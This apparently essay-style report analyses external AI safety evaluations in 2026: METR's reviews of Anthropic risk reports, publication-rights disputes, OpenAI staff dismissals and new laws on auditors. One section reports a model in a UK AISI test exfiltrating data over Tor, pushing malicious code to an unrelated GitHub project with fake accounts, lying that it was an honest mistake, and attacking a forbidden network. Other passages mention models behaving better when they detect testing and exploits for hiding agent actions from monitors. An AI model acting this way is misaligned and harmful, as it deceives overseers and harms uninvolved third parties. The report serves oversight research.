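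METR began the review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team some of the non-public evidence behind its claims. The two sides could talk in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two versions of the review on 27 April. One version judged the risk report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by admitting the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published the review on 8 May and advised readers to rely on the original version.

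The corrections removed two of METR's objections, one it had rated significant and one it had rated minor. The others stayed in both versions. The lowest answer in the survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could bias the result, although METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI systems ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dangerously.

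METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. The two sides had settled the facts of the survey and agreed about the risk, but they still disagreed about what the survey could prove.

METR had already used two versions in its March 2026 review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It assessed the text of 11 February and then a revised text received on 3 March (METR, 2026). In the 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times (METR, 2025). Publishing both versions lets readers see which changes the outside reviewer secured. The weakness is that METR dropped its two objections in May because it expected corrections, before seeing them in the public report. It did promise a further review if the revised text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

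Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly, throughout the work, that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review was never published.

### The argument over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

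By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. A week later, it announced the terms under which METR can publish without Anthropic's approval.

Reuters' story cannot have caused the first movement, because it reported that movement. But the reporters may already have been asking questions, and the companies were under other pressure. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation. In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives had signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation but did not specify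 how it should work. The companies needed evaluators willing to take part, and evaluators had a reason to hold out for better terms.

The dispute escalated and narrowed at almost the same time, but it narrowed unevenly because Anthropic kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even when nobody says so, that they give something up for their privileged access.

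### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the evidence

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers described the review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

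The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

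Two organisations that agree on a model's risk rating for different reasons can have good reason to disagree about the next model. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a company can carry them over to a more capable model and check that they still work. But if the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, that reason for reassurance weakens as capabilities improve.

Anthropic could veto or redact the text, as with the May review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all of its conclusions. The disagreement over the evidence stayed on the record and was neither settled nor escalated.

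METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. This time METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described about 11 weeks of data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

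This continued an argument from May, when METR complained that Anthropic's report ignored acceleration short of full automation and recommended that Anthropic report other measures of progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms used computing power. By November, METR had enough data to estimate the acceleration itself. Wider access had improved the evidence and sharpened the disagreement, because METR could now dispute Anthropic's account of its own progress.

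Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day on X. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster.

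The second reason is harder to dismiss than ordinary commercial secrecy because it is a safety argument. It is also hard to test, since METR could not explain why a particular detail was harmless without revealing it. But the terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers knew they were seeing an incomplete case. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position under its safety policy, which would give readers two estimates to compare.

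### Two parties, two accounts

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so Anthropic and AISI were both parties.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

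In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means and guessed that the simulated target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then submitted malicious code to a project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and used a fake account to press for its approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

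AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The instructions for some tasks also mistakenly barred the model from a network it needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

Neither organisation put all the blame on the other. In August, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic first called for a broader discussion of how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said that this incident and its own earlier ones reflected poor operational security as well as its models' biased reasoning and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

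On 23 October, each organisation published a longer analysis. Kumari (2026) called this a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, but the organisations had worked separately. A single text would probably have had to play down the point they still disagreed on.

AISI's researchers built simulated copies of the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), they gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked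 directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other developers.

Anthropic replayed the original run from chosen points. From one of them, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs.

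Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the comparison and that newer models behaved much better, but they differ on why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognised the test. If that is the reason, the improvement might disappear outside testing.

More data could narrow this disagreement. Suppose that a newer model attacks in 8 of 100 simulated runs, and that its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test in 80 of them. If it attacks in 1 of those 80 runs and in 7 of the other 20, its attack rate is about 1% when it mentions a possible test and 35% when it doesn't. Its low overall rate would then probably be due largely to recognising the test. If it attacks in 6 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, the rates are about 8% and 10%, and Anthropic's explanation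 looks stronger. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, but an outsider with access to both sets of runs could still make it and check that the organisations counted an "attack" in the same way.

Both October analyses came from parties to the incident. AISI also limited *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to the model's conduct and described its own security improvements elsewhere. As a result, there are two detailed accounts of why Mythos 5 attacked, but AISI has been the main source on its own decisions. Anthropic planned to have METR, which had neither trained the model nor designed the test, review this incident along with Anthropic's own.

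The incident may have reduced AISI's access to Anthropic's models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing. This does not prove that the two were in dispute, since Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests as part of a wider security review. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

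### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood. The three made their case publicly on 8 October, in posts on X and a letter to the company's safety leadership.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when, and gave him nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor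 what AI agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He called the dismissals a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

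Wang was dismissed for a different stated reason, accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. She had helped to popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

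In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and others. They said the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes, and encouraged critical debate about safety. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the breaches, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

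OpenAI later said that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story. OpenAI also released an internal memo, shared with staff before the three went public, in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

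Parts of these accounts are compatible. Korbak may have believed that everything he told METR was part of his job, while his managers may have sincerely believed that some of it broke the rules. The public does not know the crucial facts, which are what each researcher shared or accessed, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way. METR knows what it received from Korbak and Balesni, but not whether OpenAI had authorised them to share it. METR also could not easily have taken a side, because it owed OpenAI confidentiality and was seeking further access.

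The dispute shows that admitting an outsider can put staff at risk. Staff who had previously discussed incidents only with colleagues now had to decide, several times a day, how much they could tell a visitor. The outsider's contract gives it some protection if it makes a mistake about confidentiality, but an employee who makes one can lose their job. A written rule on what staff could share would have given both sides something to check. Anthropic's later terms for METR come close to such a rule, since they let Anthropic employees share anything outside listed categories.

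Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. The researchers also feared that staff would become more cautious, which is harder to check because there is no record of conversations that never took place.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November, the same week the company announced its four assessors. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

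METR and Redwood could not have investigated that accusation, because OpenAI's own conduct was outside the scope of their review. A court can order a company to produce documents and can hear its employees under oath, so the lawsuit could address the questions that OpenAI kept out of the review.

A wider review might not have prevented the suit. California was concerned with many incidents, and a frank account of OpenAI's decisions could have given the state more evidence. The lawsuit may also make later reviews harder, since OpenAI's lawyers now have a reason to worry about what employees tell an assessor. Aviation law reduces this problem by keeping the safety board's report out of damages suits, but no such rule protects AI reviews.

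### Publication rights and results

The table lists nine disputes. It separates the two parts of METR's disagreement with Anthropic's February report because only one ended.

| Dispute | Type | Outsider's power to publish | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transcripts, Hugging Face inquiry | Access | Yes, subject to redaction | Private talks and drafts | Settled with more data |
| Missing survey answer and wording, February report | Fact | Yes, subject to veto | Private channel, then published reviews | Settled; METR expected corrections |
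| Value of the survey, February report | Method | Yes, subject to veto | Private channel, then published reviews | Open; conclusion agreed |
| Misalignment section, August report | Method | Yes, subject to veto | Published review | Open; conclusion agreed |
| Research section, August report | Method and redaction | Yes, subject to redaction | Published review and reply on X | Open; conclusion partly agreed |
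| Control of evaluators' reports | Publication | Not yet agreed | Private talks, then the press | Escalated, but narrowed |
| Mythos 5 test at AISI | Cause | No outsider had reported | Separate reports by both parties | Open on one point |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Staff contact with outsiders | None for the staff concerned | X, a letter to safety leadership, the press | Escalated; unresolved |
| California v. OpenAI | Company conduct | No outsider in the dispute | Court | Escalated; pending |

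In five of the nine disputes, an outsider could publish its view, at least conditionally. Two of those were settled, three stayed open and none escalated. Three of the other four escalated. If the three escalations were distributed at random among the nine disputes, the chance of all three falling in this group of four would be 4 in 84, or about 5%.

The apparently good evidence that a right to publish dissent keeps disputes from escalating depends heavily on how one classifies a few cases. The talks over publication reached the press but also made progress. If they count as narrowed instead of escalated, two escalations remain, and the chance that both would fall in the group of four without publishing power rises to 6 in 36, or about 17%. The evidence linking publishing power to settlement is weaker still. If the two settled disputes had fallen at random, both would have landed in the group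 with publishing power about 28% of the time.

The disputes also differ in more important ways than publication rights. Both settled disputes concerned facts that either side could check, such as whether an employee had answered a question. The open disputes with METR are about how much evidence is enough, which no document can settle. A dismissal or an accusation of recklessness affects people's careers or a company's legal liability, so a right to publish a technical opinion would have done little to calm the dispute over either.

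The nine cases are also not independent. Four come from METR's reviews of Anthropic, and the dismissals and the lawsuit both followed the Hugging Face attack. Companies may give better terms to evaluators they expect to get on with. If so, good relations would explain both the right to publish and the lack of escalation.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows how many disputes are missing from the public record. Suppose reviewers raise 30 objections under contracts that give the company a veto over publication. The company accepts 12, lets 8 appear in print and suppresses 10. The public would see 8 open disagreements and perhaps a few of the corrections, and might conclude that the veto does no harm. Disputes settled in private also go unpublished, which makes settlement look rarer than it is.

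Even a set this small can disprove a general claim. METR's November review shows that a right to publish does not guarantee that a disagreement will be settled. Its May review shows that an outsider can win a correction even when the company holds a veto. The three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports show that a company can allow sharp criticism to be published without immediately ending the relationship. How often any of this happens is unknown.

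### Steps for handling a disagreement

The cases suggest the following steps for a company and an outsider.

1. **Write each objection down separately.** METR gave Anthropic an itemised list and rated each point as minor, significant or critical. This allowed it to drop two objections without weakening the others.
2. **Ask what evidence would end the disagreement.** If the answer is a log, a survey form or another test run, the company should produce it by an agreed date. If neither side can name any evidence, they are probably disagreeing about judgement and should go straight to step 4.
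3. **Correct the facts in the original document.** The outsider should keep its objection in print until it has seen the corrected text, then say what changed.
4. **Publish differences of judgement in both sides' words.** Each side should state its conclusion and what would change its mind. A compromise sentence that both can sign may tell readers less than two clear ones.
5. **Explain what a redaction does to the argument.** If the evidence must stay private, the outsider can at least say whether the missing material makes the company's case stronger or weaker.
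6. **Give employees written permission to talk.** It should list what they may not share and name someone who can answer a doubtful case within a day. If the company later accuses an employee of a breach, it should give the employee the particulars in writing.
7. **Exchange drafts when both sides are parties.** Two organisations that each had a part in an incident should agree on basic definitions and counts, then let an outsider test the points that remain.
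8. **Name the next forum in advance.** An unresolved objection might go to a senior executive for five working days, then to a board committee for ten. After that, the outsider should be free to publish it. A danger to people outside the company should go to them and to the relevant authority immediately, whatever stage the argument has reached.

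## What keeps an arrangement going

An outsider that publishes an objection still has to work with the company afterwards. In most AI reviews, the company decides whether to invite the outsider back, so it can end the relationship without dismissing anyone. Money, staff numbers and secrecy rules add to the pressure. Laws and public commitments could relieve some of it, but most of those covering outside evaluators have not yet taken effect.

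### The next invitation

METR admitted that concern about future investigations affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report, for two reasons. One was self-interest, since METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. The other was that it wanted to avoid giving developers a reason to keep outsiders away after a serious incident. For the second reason, an evaluator that never expected to work with OpenAI again could still write gently to keep other developers willing to let outsiders in.

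Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how strong this pressure can be. Suppose that a candid report is worth 10 to the outsider, counting both the outsider's reputation and the good the report does, and that a softened report is worth 7. If the outsider always softens its reports, it has a 90% chance of being invited back after each visit, so it can expect ten visits in all, worth 70. If it is always candid, the chance is 50%, so it can expect two visits, worth 20.

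| What the company does after a candid report | Expected visits | Value of always being candid | Value of always softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the outsider back 50% of the time | 2 | 20 | 70 |
| Invites the outsider back 80% of the time | 5 | 50 | 70 |
| Cannot refuse the next visit | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Cannot refuse, but restricts access so that later visits are worth half as much | 10 | 55 | 70 |

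In the last two rows, the visits still end 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of staff.

An observer in this example does better by being candid only if the chance of being invited back after a candid report stays above about 86%. A company could therefore make it worthwhile to soften reports by lowering that chance from 90% to 80%. Nobody could detect so small a change from the handful of AI reviews so far, and the company's own managers might not notice it.

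If the company cannot refuse the next visit, candour becomes the better choice for the outsider. But the last row shows that this also depends on access. If a law guaranteed the visit but let the company decide what the outsider saw, the outsider could still have the same reason to be gentle.

The calculation assumes that readers do not notice when an outsider softens its reports. If they did, the reports would be less useful to the company too, since companies invite outsiders largely because the public does not trust the companies' own accounts. This gives a company some reason to tolerate criticism, particularly when its reputation is already poor.

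The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2026 that evaluators' familiarity with AI companies makes them less adversarial, and that this is a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to undergo evaluation. Under a government mandate, evaluators could risk damaging the relationship. Leicht conceded that social ties would still create blind spots and suggested rotating evaluators. Rotation also means that outsiders have no invitation to protect, because they will leave after the report whatever it contains. But each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

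### Money

METR says it accepts no compensation for its assessments, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free computing. In one report, it disclosed that this free access and its work with unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported these disclosures and added that METR had recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

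METR would depend on the companies' goodwill even if it paid for everything it used, because a donor could replace the free computing but could not buy access to an unreleased model.

Accenture has a more familiar kind of conflict of interest with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, besides the paid evaluation, the two companies run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. NPR reported that this other business encourages large organisations to adopt Anthropic's tools, and that neither company's press release on the evaluation addressed the potential conflict. If Accenture found a serious problem with Claude, publishing it could annoy a client and hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make.

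In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR would meet that standard and Accenture would not, but the standard does not cover free computing or friendships.

Refusing fees is harder for the field as a whole, because somebody has to pay the staff. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An article in Tech Policy Press called the funding of independent assessors brittle, since many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

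Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Alternatively, several companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could choose the recipients. No single company could then cut off an evaluator it disliked, although the companies could still shrink the fund together.

### Capacity

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access given to METR's team at Anthropic but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests. Anthropic had compared itself to large banks, which have teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. Krell suggested judging Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators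 as its models become more capable.

Very small teams have found serious flaws. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers from METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape security limits and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Checking repairs takes another visit, which the company also has to agree to.

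The number of flaws found is also a poor guide to how many remain. A small team can estimate this if two people search separately. Suppose Ana found 10 flaws, Ben found 8, and 2 were on both lists. Ben found a fifth of Ana's flaws, so he probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which would make the total about 40. Together they found 16, leaving about 24. The true numbers are probably higher, since both will have found the easy ones. Even so, a report with this estimate would be more useful than a list of 16 flaws alone.

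Evaluators often lack time as well as people. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, although AEF-1, the evaluators' minimum conditions, puts the time often needed at 20 or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four business days, NPR reported. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release and expected the shortage of time to get worse.

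The field cannot grow quickly. It has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit, Fathom, has promoted laws on independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have usually had some contact with the companies they would assess. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to both embed evaluators and investigate incidents, but warns against relying on it alone.

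### Secrecy

The proposed ban on working at two companies at once, which Reuters reported, would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

In the repeated game, having other work can make candour the better choice for the outsider. Suppose that the outsider can do other work worth 6.5 in place of each visit. A candid visit is then worth only 3.5 more than the other work, and a softened visit only 0.5 more. Two candid visits add 7 and ten softened visits add 5, so the outsider does better by being candid even though the company refuses half of all candid reviewers. Without the other work, softening was far better. An outsider barred from other AI companies would lose much of its alternative work and so have more to fear from a refusal.

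Restricting individuals instead of organisations, as METR does with its Anthropic team, would protect most of the same secrets and still let the organisation serve several companies.

Secrecy can also discourage the company's own staff from talking to outsiders. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside parties. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed Balesni's account of the dismissals. If the fear is real and lasts, an outside team could keep its contract but learn much less.

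### The White House accord and Congress

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could keep the pledge by hiring one firm for a narrow task and publishing nothing.

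The accord has had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements with four assessors supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. But thezvi pointed out that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge of "employee-like access". A loose public standard can make it easier for a company to drop its own stricter promise.

Congress has not passed a law on outside evaluators. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

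Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which leaked in September. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment" (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). An evaluator's conclusion would then carry legal weight, which would give the company more reason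 to care who the evaluator was.

The draft would have overridden parts of state law, and thezvi objected that the federal standard it offered in exchange was too weak. Cimino replied that Anthropic would make clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators.

### State laws and the European code

States have gone further than Congress. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law weakens auditors' incentive to soften findings because companies cannot avoid an audit. It does not remove that incentive, because companies still commission the audits and could replace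 a harsh auditor with a more lenient one.

California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September that regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains their terms. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out audits for compliance with state AI rules from 2029. They may not carry out an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months.

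If Accenture audited Anthropic in this way, the state would have to decide whether their joint business group broke the rule on outside interests. The embedded work Anthropic has announced may not count as such an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of approved "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A company therefore has a reason to commission an audit and to want a clean one, which makes the rules on independence more important.

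The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create separate California standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Newsom brought forward the preparations on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The order also calls for advice on requiring large developers to embed these organisations on site.

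The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would assess developers continuously, with sufficient access to their models, and would give regulators unredacted findings. The public report could then omit trade secrets while the government's copy included them.

CalMatters reported other proposals relevant to these pressures. The state could revoke the licences of auditors that lacked independence, and would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service that might eventually give evaluators an alternative to companies' free credits.

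If the state assigned the auditors, companies could no longer punish a critic by hiring someone else. But auditors would then have a reason to please the agency that gave them work, and might exaggerate a risk if its officials wanted to look tough. Publishing the auditor's evidence, with agreed redactions, would help expose errors in either direction.

The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

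The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reported. The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The code does not define what these terms mean in practice, so a company could call four days for a test adequate, and the evaluator would have no set minimum to cite.

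### Voluntary schemes and mandates

The main advantage of voluntary schemes is speed. The Hugging Face inquiry began the day after METR published its proposal, whereas Illinois has allowed almost 18 months between signing its law and requiring an audit. Voluntary terms can also improve quickly, as Anthropic's did in October.

Staff may also be more candid with invited observers than with inspectors. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but if the law required access, the company's lawyers might prepare every answer and supply only the records the law listed. Leicht made a similar argument against sending in government officials, saying that evaluators already know the people and habits of AI companies and that an internal Slack channel would "go quiet" if security officials joined it.

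These advantages depend on the company's willingness to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A mandate would also cover companies that never invite outside evaluators. Currently, a company that admits outsiders risks an embarrassing report that a more secretive rival avoids.

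Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's position on legislation, pointed out that the latest version of its safety policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets this beside costly steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, including a delay to one of its models. Both the withdrawal and the voluntary steps depended on the company's judgement at the time.

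Leicht proposed a quicker substitute for legislation. The White House would tell companies that it expects them to admit evaluators, and would call them when it wants an investigation. Companies preparing to go public would be reluctant to refuse. Leicht would prefer a law but doubted that Congress would pass one in time. A new president or a change of mind could end this informal arrangement overnight, as a change of administration ended the Cyber Safety Review Board.

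A law could leave the voluntary schemes in place while covering what a company might use to punish a critic: the next visit, the choice of evaluator, and the minimum time and records an evaluator gets. Companies could still offer more than the minimum, and evaluators could still choose their own methods. The NTSB already combines compulsion and cooperation like this, with its subpoenas and party system.

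### Which AI arrangements have passed the test

The test of an arrangement's stability is whether the parties use it again, on equal or better terms, after an unwelcome finding. Few AI schemes are old enough to have faced this test.

| Scheme | Unwelcome finding | What has followed, or what would test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, in May 2026 and later | Further reviews in October and November, the last with wider access | Stable so far |
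| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Too recent to judge | Renewal after a critical report by the team | Untested |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face inquiry | Yes, in August 2026 | METR has a new but different task at OpenAI | Partly tested |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Yes, several vulnerabilities | OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment | Pending |
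| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not clear from its pilot review | A second review is under way; a critical one would be the test | Untested |
| Accenture at Anthropic | None yet | A critical report, then renewal | Untested |
| Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | None yet | Critical reports, then renewal | Untested |
| METR's four-company Frontier Risk Report | Yes, on the behaviour of internal agents | A second round with the same companies | Untested |
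| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange | Yes, on both sides | A second exchange on equal terms | Untested |

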